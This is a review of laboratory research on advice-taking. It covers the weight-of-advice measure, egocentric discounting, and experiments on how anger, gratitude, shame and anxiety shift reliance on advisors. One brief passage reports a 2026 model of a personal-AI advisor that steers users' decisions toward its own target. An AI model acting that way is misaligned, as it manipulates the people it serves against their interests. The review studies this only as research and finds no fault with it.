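# How emotion, stress and time pressure change the use of advice

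## How advice-taking is measured

Advice-taking is the revision of a judgement after hearing someone else's opinion on the same matter. Laboratory research on it took its present form in the 1990s, and one of its steadiest findings is that people usually move only part of the way towards the advice they receive. Participants typically work in calm conditions. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), for example, students estimated the distances between European capitals with no time limit. Outside the laboratory, advice often reaches people who are angry, frightened, tired or short of time. To find out whether such pressure makes people listen more or less, and whether they still listen to the right advice, researchers need a way to measure how far a person has listened.

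### The judge-advisor system

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, which the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. One participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate of the same quantity, and then makes a final estimate alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions, notes that this closely resembles AI-assisted decision-making, in which a person decides after seeing a system's recommendation.

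An experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the procedure. Thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then answered the same questions again, with their first answer on the screen beside the answer of another student, identified only by a letter. A computer drew the other student's answer at random from a pool of 50 that students had given in an earlier study. The participants were not told the correct dates during the experiment. They earned a bonus of one shekel for each final estimate with a smaller than average error, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

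The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a judge first guesses 150, receives advice of 170 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 20 units between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

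The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The vertical bars also remove direction, so a judge who hears 170 and moves away from it, from 150 to 145, scores 0.25, the same as one who moves to 155. Without the bars the first judge scores −0.25, and researchers then typically set the score to zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this practice biases the average upwards, because it treats moving away from advice as ignoring it. In calm conditions the distortion is small. Over 95% of the final estimates in Yaniv's experiment lay between the first estimate and the advice. The distortion could be larger when the judge is angry at the advisor, because one would expect such a judge to move away from the advice.

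### Egocentric discounting and the right weight

The students in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average below 0.5. They had no good reason to favour their own estimates, since they and their advisors came from the same population and the advisors were on average slightly closer to the truth (off by 49.6 years, compared with 56.1 for the students). Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than an equally good one from someone else.

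The benchmark is 0.5 because two people who are about equally well informed often err in different directions, and averaging their estimates cancels part of the error. In Yaniv's sample question, the judge's first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge is 36 years too late, the advisor is 39 years too early, and the midpoint is off by only a year and a half. Errors seldom cancel so closely, but over many questions the cancellation favours the midpoint when judge and advisor are equally well informed.

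The best weight to put on advice depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor each are. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive this weight for two people whose errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth. If J is the judge's error variance (the average squared error) and A is the advisor's, the best weight is J / (J + A). When J and A are equal, the formula gives 0.5. When J is 3 and A is 1, it gives 0.75, so a judge who averages the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, is still discounting it.

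The same algebra can be used to calculate how much accuracy a judge loses by discounting advice. A judge who is exactly as good as the advisor but gives the advice a weight of only 0.25 behaves as if the advisor's error variance were three times the judge's own. The final estimates then keep 62.5% of the original error variance, compared with 50% for a plain average, so even a small weight on advice provides most of the benefit of averaging. Yaniv's data fit this pattern. The best weight in hindsight averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave the advice, but closing that gap on every trial would have cut their errors by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

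Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, built an experiment in which the right weight to give advice is known in advance. German students estimated the annual rainfall of 72 Asian cities from the readings of up to five weather stations. A simulated advisor had other, equally precise readings, and the students could see how many. The right weight is the advisor's share of all the readings, so advice based on twice as many readings as the student has should get a weight of 0.667. The students gave too little weight to informed advice. They gave it 0.44 instead of 0.5 when they and the advisor had equal numbers of readings, and 0.89 instead of 1 when only the advisor had any. In the same session, they gave a weight of 0.08 instead of 0 to advice they knew was a guess, because the advisor had no readings.

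Why people discount advice is less settled. Yaniv's explanation is that judges can recall the reasons behind their own estimate but have no access to the advisor's. In the rainfall task, however, judges knew what kind of evidence the advisor had and how much of it, and they still gave the advice a weight below 0.5, so hidden reasons are probably not the full explanation. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting as a caution that people bring to the laboratory because it serves them outside it, where trusting too readily can end very badly. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an advisor who has their own target and chooses each recommendation to pull the final decision towards it. The case for meeting halfway assumes evenly scattered errors, and that assumption fails with such an advisor. Whether a low weight is a mistake therefore depends on what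 the advisor knows and wants.

### Ignoring, averaging and adopting

A mean weight of 0.25 can arise in different ways. Every judge might move a quarter of the way toward the advice, or half the judges might ignore it while the other half move halfway. Real data look more like the second case. In Yaniv's first experiment, the weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of trials, around the middle in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%. Schultze and Chen found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In their second experiment, German students most often ignored the advice, while Chinese students most often gave the same advice and their own estimate equal weight, although the mean weights were fairly close, at 0.37 for the Germans and 0.44 for the Chinese.

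Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, presented a statistical model that fits this pattern, the dual-hurdle model. In the first stage, the judge declines the advice, adopts it fully or decides to compromise. In the second, a judge who decided to compromise chooses a weight between 0 and 1. The model estimates the probabilities of the three choices separately from the size of the compromise, so researchers can see which stage an influence affects. Himmelstein and Budescu applied it to data in which people had given more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. They found the preference in the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's answer fully.

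A meta-analysis presented in 2026 fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise, defined as any weight strictly between 0 and 1, was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. Studies and individuals varied widely, though, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The broad definition of compromise makes the result easier to reconcile with four older experiments by Soll and Larrick, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise. In those experiments, judges chose one estimate outright in close to half of the cases, took the simple average in about a fifth, and used some other mixture in the rest.

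Suppose a deadline cuts the mean weight from 0.40 to 0.30. This could happen because every judge trusts the advisor a little less, or because a quarter of the judges have stopped reading the advice while the others use it exactly as before. A better argument from the advisor might persuade judges who have become more sceptical, but it would have no effect on those who don't read it.

### What the pooled studies cover

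The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues is the largest published summary of weights of advice, combining 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The pooled weight is 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be somewhat lower, because tests for publication bias suggested that studies with small weights were missing.

Age, gender and the individualism of the country did not explain the differences between studies. When the promising predictors were put into one model, only information about the advisor's quality still had an independent effect. Judges moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor quality. The difference between neutral and poor is uncertain. It is statistically significant in the combined model (p = 0.037), but the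 discussion section treats the two groups as no different.

These percentages concern reputation, which may not match the quality of the advice. The accuracy of the advice also predicted its weight when tested by itself, but Bailey and colleagues could code accuracy for only 35% of the effects and left it out of the combined model. The result therefore does not show that judges respond to reputation alone.

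The meta-analysis does not examine the effects of emotion, stress or time limits. Bailey and colleagues coded twelve characteristics of the studies, from the judges' age to the form of payment, but not how the judges felt or how long they had. At least eleven of the 129 samples come from work on feelings such as anger and anxiety, and one more comes from a study of sleep deprivation, but the analysis does not separate angry judges from calm ones. Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist who co-wrote several of the emotion experiments, is an author on 20 of the samples, so the pooled figure and the emotion findings are not fully independent evidence.

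The pooled studies also cover a narrow range of situations. Judges dealt with the advisor through a computer in 111 of the samples and face to face in only two, and every study asked for a number. A leader who hears "do not do this" has to choose between actions, and the weight of advice has no direct equivalent for that kind of choice.

### Kinds of pressure and kinds of outcome

"Pressure" covers several conditions that experiments have to separate. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) distinguish incidental from integral emotions. An incidental emotion has a cause unrelated to the decision, as when someone furious about a parking fine has to forecast sales. An integral emotion comes from the decision or its possible consequences, such as the dread of a minister deciding whether to start a war. A real crisis can easily produce both, but researchers have seldom studied them together,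 and little is known about their combined effect.

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. In the common definition, according to *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, the demand exceeds what the person feels able to cope with. Catecholamines, which include adrenaline, surge almost at once, while cortisol rises more slowly and some of its effects appear only about an hour after the stress begins. A person who gets advice five minutes after a shock is therefore in a different bodily state from one who gets it an hour later. Because the response is physical, experimenters can check that they have produced it. *Acute stress during witnessing injustice shifts third-party interventions from punishing the perpetrator* reports higher salivary cortisol, faster heart rates and more negative feelings in the stressed group than in the controls.

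Time pressure is a limit that gives decision-makers less time than they would otherwise take. A deadline may cause stress, but a practised person can be short of time and still calm, so researchers cannot draw conclusions about stress just from imposing a deadline.

Emotion, stress and time pressure could each alter three separate outcomes. The first is how much advice a judge uses, which researchers measure with the weight of advice. The second is discernment, which means giving good advice more weight than bad. A judge whose weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for both good and bad advice uses more advice but is no more discerning. The third is the accuracy of the final decision, which researchers usually express as the average distance between the final estimate and the truth.

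Yaniv's third experiment shows how much the three measures can differ. A computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's first estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The advice was not labelled as helpful or unhelpful. The students gave the helpful advice an average weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful advice about 0.28, which shows slight but real discernment. When the advice was far from their own view, the less knowledgeable students gave more weight to the unhelpful advice (0.34) than to the helpful advice (0.29).

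Overall, the students used slightly more advice than those in the first experiment, with a mean weight of about 0.31 against 0.27, but they gained far less from it. In the first experiment, advice from real fellow students cut the average error by a fifth, from 56.2 years to 44.8. The computer's mixture cut it only from 65.6 years to 63.4, which was not statistically significant.

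## Anger and gratitude

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008), the best-known study of emotion and advice, proposes that people carry a feeling about one person over to another. The feeling changes how much they trust the advisor, and trust changes how much weight they give to the advice. Other researchers cannot check the study's data, since Schweitzer reports that he never had the raw data. His report appears on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from. Later experiments have nevertheless built on the explanation or challenged it.

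### How a feeling about one person reaches another

Psychologists call the first step misattribution. In the 1980s Schwarz and Clore asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, and got higher ratings on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when they prompted people to attribute their mood to the weather before asking. People seem to treat a mood as information about whatever they are judging, unless they notice where it came from.

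Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), in *Feeling and Believing*, applied the idea to trust and added that a feeling should spread most easily to a judgement when its usual cause is the same kind of thing as what is being judged. Anger and gratitude are usually about what someone else did, guilt and pride are about what one did oneself, and sadness is about circumstances. A manager who leaves a client meeting angry at someone may mistake that anger for a bad feeling about the subordinate who walks in next. This is less likely if the manager feels guilty, because guilt is about the manager's own conduct.

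Dunn and Schweitzer asked 161 travellers at a train station to write about a time when they had felt angry, grateful, proud or guilty. In what looked like a separate survey, the travellers then rated a coworker or acquaintance on ten questions, such as how likely the person was to repay a $40 loan. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.74 in the gratitude group and 4.47 in the anger group. The pride and guilt groups gave almost identical ratings, 5.12 and 5.07, although pride is pleasant and guilt is not.

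Two further experiments found limits to the effect. In one, 107 students watched either a comedy act or scenes of an Amish man being harassed, then rated how much they trusted a student they had seen in a filmed interview. The angry students trusted him less than the happy ones (4.87 against 5.44). The ratings were nearly equal (5.33 against 5.39) when a message on the screen first mentioned that short film clips can influence emotions. Students who read the message were about as angry as those who did not, but it seems to have stopped them from applying their anger to the interviewee.

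In the other experiment, 175 students rated their trust in a fellow student whom they knew either slightly or well. For slight acquaintances, trust was 4.45 after anger, 5.06 in a neutral group and 5.77 after gratitude. For people the students knew well, the emotions made no detectable difference. Trust in these people was already high, which left less room for gratitude to raise it but does not explain why anger failed to lower it. An unrelated bad mood therefore seems more likely to reduce trust in a new advisor than in an old colleague.

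Nobody received advice in these experiments. To link trust to the use of advice, Gino and Schweitzer relied on a 2001 finding by Sniezek and Van Swol that judges follow advisors more closely the more they trust them.

### The film-clip experiments

In Gino and Schweitzer's first experiment, 109 undergraduates looked at photographs of three strangers and estimated each one's weight. They then watched a film clip of under four minutes, which the experimenters presented as part of a separate study of imagination. The anger clip, from *My Bodyguard*, showed a man suffering unfair treatment. The gratitude clip, from *Awakenings*, showed a man's coworkers doing him an unexpected favour. The neutral clip showed fish at the Great Barrier Reef. Students in the two emotion groups wrote about how they would feel in the situation they had watched, and the neutral group wrote about their daily activities.

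The students then saw the photographs again, each with an estimate that supposedly came from another participant. Gino and Schweitzer had made these estimates by taking the true weight and adding or subtracting a random number between 2 and 10 pounds, and every student saw the same three. The students had rated their emotions before the clip, but they rated the feelings it produced only after their final estimates, because naming a feeling can weaken its effect. The clips appear to have worked, since the anger group rated its anger at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 1.4 in the neutral group.

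The second experiment repeated the procedure with 107 people, nearly all of them students, who received $7 each. Before seeing the advice, they also answered ten questions about how much they trusted the advisor, whom they knew only as Participant 11.

| | Anger | Neutral | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Mean weight of advice | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Average error of final estimate (pounds) | 19.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
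| Improvement on first estimate (pounds) | 4.7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Mean weight of advice | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Trust in the advisor (1 to 7) | 2.39 | 2.84 | 4.67 |
| Average error of final estimate (pounds) | 20.8 | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Improvement on first estimate (pounds) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

Both emotions significantly changed the weight of advice in both experiments, but gratitude had about three times the effect of anger. Gratitude raised the mean weight by 0.28 and 0.26, while anger lowered it by 0.10 and 0.08. Calm students already gave the advice so little weight that anger could not lower it much.

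Gino and Schweitzer ran a mediation analysis on the second experiment to test whether the emotions changed the use of advice by changing trust in the advisor. Grateful participants gave the advice 0.34 more weight than angry ones did. They also trusted the advisor 2.29 points more, and each additional point of trust was associated with 0.10 more weight. When the analysis controlled for trust, the difference in weight between the two groups fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Trust therefore accounted for about two thirds of the effect. A Sobel test, which checks whether such an indirect effect could be due to chance, gave Z = 4.23 (p < 0.001).

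This is weaker support for the chain than it appears from the figures. The analysis compared gratitude with anger and left out the neutral group, so it does not show that trust explains anger's own, smaller effect. Gino and Schweitzer also measured trust without manipulating it, so anything else that gratitude changed along with trust could have produced the same pattern. The trust questions themselves seem unlikely to have influenced how people used the advice, because the weights were almost the same in the first experiment, which had no such questions.

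The content of the questions matters more. Participants rated whether Participant 11 would turn up for coffee, post an important letter or pay for breaking something. In one item they rated whether they could rely on information from Participant 11, but they never rated whether Participant 11 was good at guessing weights.

### Why gratitude improved the estimates

Grateful participants gave the most accurate final estimates in both experiments. These were significantly more accurate than the neutral group's in the first experiment (p = 0.033) but not in the second (p = 0.097). In both experiments, however, grateful participants improved on their first estimates significantly more than the neutral group did.

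The evidence that anger made people less accurate is weaker. The paper's abstract describes angry participants as less accurate than neutral ones, but the paper reports no test of that comparison. The published means and standard deviations give a t-value of about 0.9 in each experiment, which is far from significant. In the first experiment, the angry students improved slightly more than the neutral ones, even though they gave the advice less weight. They improved clearly less only in the second experiment.

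Gratitude helped because the advice was good and people normally made too little use of it. The participants' first estimates were off by 22 to 24 pounds on average, while the advice was never off by more than 10, so in hindsight the best weight to put on the advice was above 0.9. The participants could not know this and believed the advice came from someone like themselves. That would have justified a weight of about 0.5, and gratitude happened to bring them close to it.

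Suppose a stranger weighs 190 pounds, a judge first guesses 170 and the advice is 196. Using the average weight each group gave to advice in the first experiment, an angry judge ends up about 16 pounds from the truth, a neutral judge 13 and a grateful judge 6. If the advice is 144 instead, the order reverses, and the grateful judge is off by 34 pounds, the neutral judge by 27 and the angry judge by 24.

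Gino and Schweitzer made no prediction about accuracy, since the effect of an emotion would depend on how good the advice and the first estimates were. Kalker (2020), in *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, doubts whether measuring final accuracy was useful, because the advice was so close to the truth that using more of it was bound to help. Since nobody received bad advice, the experiments could not measure whether people could tell good advice from bad. Gratitude may have made people readier to accept any advice, whatever its quality.

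### A rival account: who the feeling is about

Anger is unpleasant and gratitude is pleasant, but both are normally about other people. An experiment with only these two emotions cannot show what happens when the feeling is about oneself. De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014), in *Emotions in advice taking*, therefore crossed valence (whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant) with agency (whether it is directed at oneself or at others). Agrawal, Han and Duhachek (2013), in *Emotional agency appraisals influence responses to preference inconsistent information*, sort shame, anger, pride and gratitude in the same way.

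| | Directed at others | Directed at oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | Gratitude: more advice use | Pride: less advice use |
| **Unpleasant** | Anger: less advice use | Shame: more advice use |

The reasoning is that such emotions involve a judgment about someone's abilities. Grateful people see others as capable and angry people see them as incapable, while pride and shame involve the same judgments about oneself. Someone who feels ashamed would therefore be expected to rely on an advisor, even though shame is as unpleasant as anger.

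Kalker describes five experiments in which de Hooge and colleagues tested this. The first compared gratitude with anger. Participants answered a question in a group, with a $25 bonus at stake, and the computer appeared to pick one member's answer at random to stand for the whole group. In the gratitude condition the question was hard and the computer always picked a correct answer, while in the anger condition the question was easy and the computer always picked a wrong one. Participants then saw which of two options an advisor preferred and marked their own preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The grateful participants followed the advisor more than the angry ones did.

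The second experiment used the same scale to compare pride with shame. Participants took an intelligence test alongside two others and saw everyone's results. In the shame condition, their score was "insufficient" while the others had done well, and in the pride condition it was the other way round. The ashamed participants followed the advice more. However, a bad test result is also a sensible reason to doubt one's own judgement, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of shame from the effect of the result itself.

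Kalker points out a flaw in how these two experiments measured advice-taking. The scale recorded only the final preference, so a participant who had agreed with the advisor from the start looked the same as someone the advice had persuaded. The third experiment avoided this problem by using numerical estimates and the weight of advice, and its results matched those of the first two.

In the fourth study, participants recalled a time when they had felt good or bad about themselves or about someone else, with no particular emotion specified. The pattern held, which suggests that it extends beyond the four named emotions. The fifth study changed only the target of the emotion, and people who were angry with themselves took more advice than people who were angry with someone else. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* (Leon, Weidemann and Bailey, 2025) describes this as anger at oneself increasing advice-taking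 and anger at someone else decreasing it.

De Hooge and colleagues report that the combination of an emotion's valence and agency affected how much advice people took by changing how capable the advisor seemed. This fits the finding of Bailey and colleagues that judges give more weight to advisors described as good.

### Anger at the advisor

In all of Gino and Schweitzer's experiments, the advisor had nothing to do with the emotion. But people often have to take advice from someone who has angered or helped them, and Gino and Schweitzer expected emotions connected with the decision to have a much larger effect than the ones they had studied. *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* (Tzioti, 2010), by one of de Hooge's co-authors, reports three experiments relevant to this expectation.

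In the first study, 90 students played a junior marketing manager and forecast the sales of two new coffee blends. They spent about ten minutes describing an occasion when they had felt very angry or very grateful. A colleague then offered their own forecasts. Half of the students imagined this colleague as the person they had just written about, and the other half imagined a stranger.

In the other two experiments, students read invented stories designed to produce the feelings, and set a sliding scale before and after receiving advice. In the first, 88 students decided whether to launch a brand of potato chips in Italy. Some read that a colleague had offered to help with a personal problem and made it worse, and others that they had turned down his help and made the problem worse themselves. In the second, 86 students chose a branding strategy for ice cream after reading either that a colleague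 had rescued one of their earlier projects or that the colleague had admired how they carried it out.

| Mean weight of advice | Advisor was part of the event | Advisor was a stranger to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee sales:** gratitude | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| **Coffee sales:** anger | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| **Potato chips:** anger | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| **Potato chips:** shame | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| **Ice cream:** gratitude | 0.42 | 0.22 |
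| **Ice cream:** pride | 0.08 | 0.28 |

When the advisor was part of the event, every emotion changed the use of advice in the direction that the valence-and-agency account predicts. Students who were angry with Thomas gave his advice almost no weight, and the spread of their scores suggests that some moved away from it. When the advisor was a stranger, the order was the reverse of the prediction in all three experiments. Angry students gave a stranger's coffee forecasts more weight than grateful students did, the opposite of what Gino and Schweitzer found. These reversed differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the three experiments don't support the idea that a feeling about one person affects the use of advice from someone unrelated.

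None of the experiments had a neutral group, and the stories produced mixed feelings. Students who read the pride story rated their gratitude at 6.8 out of 10. In all three experiments, the effect of the emotion clearly depended on whether the advisor was part of the event, but the evidence for the separate comparisons is weaker. Tzioti counts all six differences between the two columns as significant, but four would miss the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary two-sided test, with p-values between about 0.06 and 0.13.

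Ignoring Thomas may also have been reasonable. He had tried to help and had made matters worse, which is some evidence of poor judgement, although his handling of a private problem is weak evidence about the quality of his advice on potato chips in Italy. People angry at an advisor for being rude or bringing bad news would have no such evidence. Tzioti's experiments do not show whether people discount the advice of an offensive but competent advisor just as heavily.

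### Where the two accounts differ

The trust account and the perceived-ability account predict the same effects for gratitude and for anger at other people, so Gino and Schweitzer's results cannot show which is right. The accounts also overlap, because Dunn and Schweitzer list ability, alongside integrity and benevolence, among the qualities that make a person seem trustworthy, but they differ in which quality matters. If anger makes an advisor seem dishonest, proof of the advisor's honesty should restore their influence. If anger makes the advisor seem incompetent, such proof should help little, and a good track record should help more.

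The accounts differ more clearly on pride and shame. Dunn and Schweitzer found that pride and guilt left trust in other people at about the same level, so under the trust account neither should affect advice-taking much. De Hooge and colleagues found that pride and shame had opposite effects on advice-taking. These findings conflict only partly, because guilt differs somewhat from shame and a person can seem able without seeming trustworthy.

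Misattribution can also explain the effect of shame, even if the judge's view of the advisor doesn't change. Dunn and Schweitzer expected feelings about oneself to affect judgements about oneself, and explicitly predicted this for anger at oneself. A judge who is angry over their own mistake may think less of their own estimate and so move further towards the advice. Misattribution and perceived ability can therefore both explain the fifth experiment of de Hooge and colleagues. An experimenter would have to ask self-critical judges to rate their own ability and the advisor's separately to tell the two accounts apart. The advisor's rating should rise if the perceived-ability account is right, and the judge's own rating should fall if the misattribution account is right.

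When a judge is angry at the advisor, a reminder of the anger's cause should have little effect, because the judge already correctly attributes the anger to the advisor. A reminder did remove the influence of a film clip on trust, but Dunn and Schweitzer tested reminders only on ratings of trust, and Gino and Schweitzer did not test them on the use of advice.

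## Anxiety and self-confidence

Anxiety is unpleasant, like anger, but seems to have the opposite effect on the use of advice. The usual explanation is that the two emotions differ in certainty. Angry people generally feel sure about what happened and who is to blame, while anxious people do not know what will happen and feel they have little control over it. Tiedens and Linton, in *Judgment under Emotional Uncertainty*, found that feelings of certainty or uncertainty spread to unrelated judgements. They made some participants feel disgusted or happy, emotions that go with certainty, and these participants were more certain about unrelated predictions. Only one of these emotions is pleasant, so pleasantness does not explain the result.

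*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) applies this reasoning to advice, proposing that anxiety lowers people's confidence in their own judgement and that less confident people rely more on someone else's. On this account, anxiety changes how judges see their own estimates, so they can rely more on advice even if the advisor seems no more honest or able than before. The evidence comes from eight experiments, which Brooks's doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), describes in full. Other researchers cannot check these results either, since Brooks and Schweitzer both report on Many Co-Authors that they do not have the data for any of the eight.

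### The effect on the weight of advice

Experiment 1 had 102 students estimate strangers' weights before and after a film clip, as in the experiments on anger and gratitude. The anxiety clip, from *Vertical Limit*, showed a mountain-climbing accident, and the neutral clip was again about fish. The advice was always within 5% of the true weight.

Students could choose whether to see the advice, and the published weights cover only the 83 who did. Among them, the anxious students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.55 and the neutral students 0.39. These figures probably understate the effect of anxiety, because 14 of the 50 neutral students declined the advice, compared with 5 of the 52 anxious ones. If declining counts as a weight of zero, the means are 0.50 for the anxious students and 0.28 for the neutral ones.

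In Experiment 2, all 127 students received advice, and a third group watched an anger clip from *My Bodyguard*. The mean weight on advice was 0.51 after the anxiety clip, 0.36 after the neutral clip and 0.21 after the anger clip, so a generally unpleasant mood cannot explain why anxious people used more advice.

Experiment 4 produced a similar result with a different task and a different way of causing anxiety. 122 students and other adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars, then wrote about a time they had felt very anxious or about how they usually spent their evenings. The anxious group gave the advice a weight of 0.61, while the neutral group gave it 0.36. In all three experiments, the anxious participants gave the advice slightly more than half the weight, so on average they showed no egocentric discounting.

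Experiment 3 is the only one in which participants chose between options, as leaders often have to. Its 79 students had three minutes to solve a maths problem with five possible answers while listening to either the theme from *Psycho*, to make them anxious, or a neutral piece from Handel's *Water Music*. They were given a handwritten note recommending one answer, supposedly from someone who had had five minutes for the problem. None of the 35 people in a pilot study had solved it in three minutes, so the students had little else to rely on. Of the 40 anxious students, 27 (68%) chose the recommended answer, compared with 16 of the 39 neutral ones (41%).

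### Low confidence or poor concentration?

In Experiment 2, students rated statements such as "I think my initial estimates are accurate" on a seven-point scale. Confidence averaged 3.21 in the anxious group, 4.09 in the neutral group and 4.84 in the angry group. When Brooks controlled for confidence, the standardised effect of anxiety on the use of advice fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

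The effect of anger also shrank, from −0.28 to −0.11. Gino and Schweitzer had used the same clip in 2008 and attributed the effect of the emotions they induced to trust in the advisor. Experiment 2 measured confidence but not trust, so it cannot show which of the two better explains the effect of anger.

Experiment 3 also supports the confidence explanation, but less clearly. According to the text and the regression, the anxious students were less confident, yet the printed means show the reverse (3.62 for the anxious group and 3.00 for the neutral one). The two means were probably swapped. A more serious weakness is that students rated their confidence after reading the advice and before trying the problem, so the advice may already have affected their ratings.

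Anxiety might also increase the use of advice by making it harder to think. Worry takes up attention, and a distracted judge may follow the advisor because that is easier. Experiment 4 tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. This takes longer when the word names another colour, such as "RED" in yellow letters, and the extra time measures how well people are processing information. The mismatch slowed anxious participants by 8.33 seconds and neutral ones by 3.85 seconds, apparently in total over ten words.

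However, the participants whom the mismatch in the Stroop task slowed most did not use more advice once the analysis controlled for their emotional condition (p = 0.29). Confidence did predict the use of advice, and controlling for it reduced the effect of anxiety from 0.34 to 0.18. The remaining effect was still statistically significant, so about half of the effect in this experiment has some other explanation. The Stroop task is a narrow test of attention, and a different measure might have produced a different result.

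### Telling good advice from bad

Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer expected low confidence to make people worse at rejecting bad advice. Someone who is fairly sure that a jar holds between $10 and $14 will dismiss an estimate of $20, but a person who thinks it could hold anything from $5 to $25 has no reason to.

To create good and bad advice, the experimenters asked 79 other people to estimate the value of the coins in the jars. The reasonable advice was the mean of their estimates, which was $2.30 too low on average. The unreasonably high advice was two standard deviations above the mean, or $5.29 too high, and the unreasonably low advice was two standard deviations below it, or $9.90 too low.

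In Experiment 5a, 103 American adults rated how accurate and reasonable such advice was, without making estimates of their own. In Experiment 5c, 118 students received identical advice, but some were told that the advisor's past estimates had been within 25 cents of the truth 80% of the time, and others were told 50%.

Experiment 6 varied the advisor's financial interest. Its 139 students learned that their advisor had extra information about the range of values for each jar. Some read that the advisor would earn money if the student's final estimate was accurate, and the others read that the advisor would earn $1 for every 25 cents by which the student's estimate exceeded the true value.

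| | Neutral: better advice or advisor | Neutral: worse | Anxious: better | Anxious: worse | Did anxiety change the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5a:** rating of the advice (1 to 7) | 5.44 | 3.86 | 5.56 | 5.29 | p = 0.001 |
| **5c:** weight of advice, by track record | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.60 | p < 0.05 |
| **6:** weight of advice, by conflict of interest | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.61 | p < 0.07 |

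Neutral participants distinguished between better and worse advice in all three experiments, while anxious participants hardly did so in any. Similarly, in Experiment 5b, with 189 students, neutral students gave less weight to unreasonably high or low advice than to reasonable advice, while anxious students gave all three kinds about the same weight.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The key test is whether anxiety changed the gap between how much people used good and bad advice, and that change was not significant at the usual 5% level in Experiment 5b (p = 0.08) or Experiment 6. In Experiment 6 it was significant only in a narrower analysis of about 76 students whose first estimate was below the advice.

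Anxious participants sometimes weighted advice better than neutral ones. The spread of the pilot estimates implies that an ordinary guesser would come within 25 cents of the truth only about once in twenty attempts. An advisor who did so half the time would therefore be far more accurate than the students in Experiment 5c and would deserve a weight well above 0.5. The neutral students gave this advisor a weight of 0.11. They distinguished between the two advisors but badly underused both, and the anxious students were closer to the right weight.

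Similarly, the advisor with a conflict of interest in Experiment 6 gave the same reasonable advice as the other advisor. This advice was slightly too low on average, although the advisor with the conflict supposedly profited from high estimates. The anxious students did not become suspicious when they should have, but this did them no harm in the experiment.

### When using more advice helps

Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer made no prediction about accuracy, and neither did the 2008 study. The effect of anxiety on accuracy depends on the quality of the advice, and we can use the algebra behind the best weight to calculate how much. If J and A are again the error variances of the judge and the advisor, a judge who gives the advice a weight of w has a final error variance of (1 − w)²J + w²A. The table applies this formula to the mean weights from Experiment 4.

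| Advisor's error variance | Error variance left, neutral judge (weight 0.36) | Error variance left, anxious judge (weight 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the judge's | 45% | 28% |
| Equal to the judge's | 54% | 52% |
| Three times the judge's | 80% | 127% |

Anxiety makes almost no difference to a judge's accuracy when the advisor is as good as the judge. When the advisor is much better, an anxious judge ends up considerably more accurate than a neutral one. When the advisor is much worse, the advice makes an anxious judge less accurate but still helps a neutral judge a little.

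The danger is greater with a self-interested advisor, whose errors don't cancel out because they all go in the same direction. Given the weights from Experiment 6, every dollar such an advisor adds to an honest estimate raises an anxious judge's final estimate by about 61 cents and a neutral judge's by 15 cents.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes the same trade-off for advice from AI. Lowering people's confidence helps when they would otherwise reject a correct recommendation, and raising it helps when they would otherwise accept a wrong one. The paper estimates that perfect control over confidence could improve performance by 47.6% in the first case and 51.6% in the second, but calls such control unrealistic. Anxiety lowers confidence whether the advice is right or wrong, so it does not provide this control.

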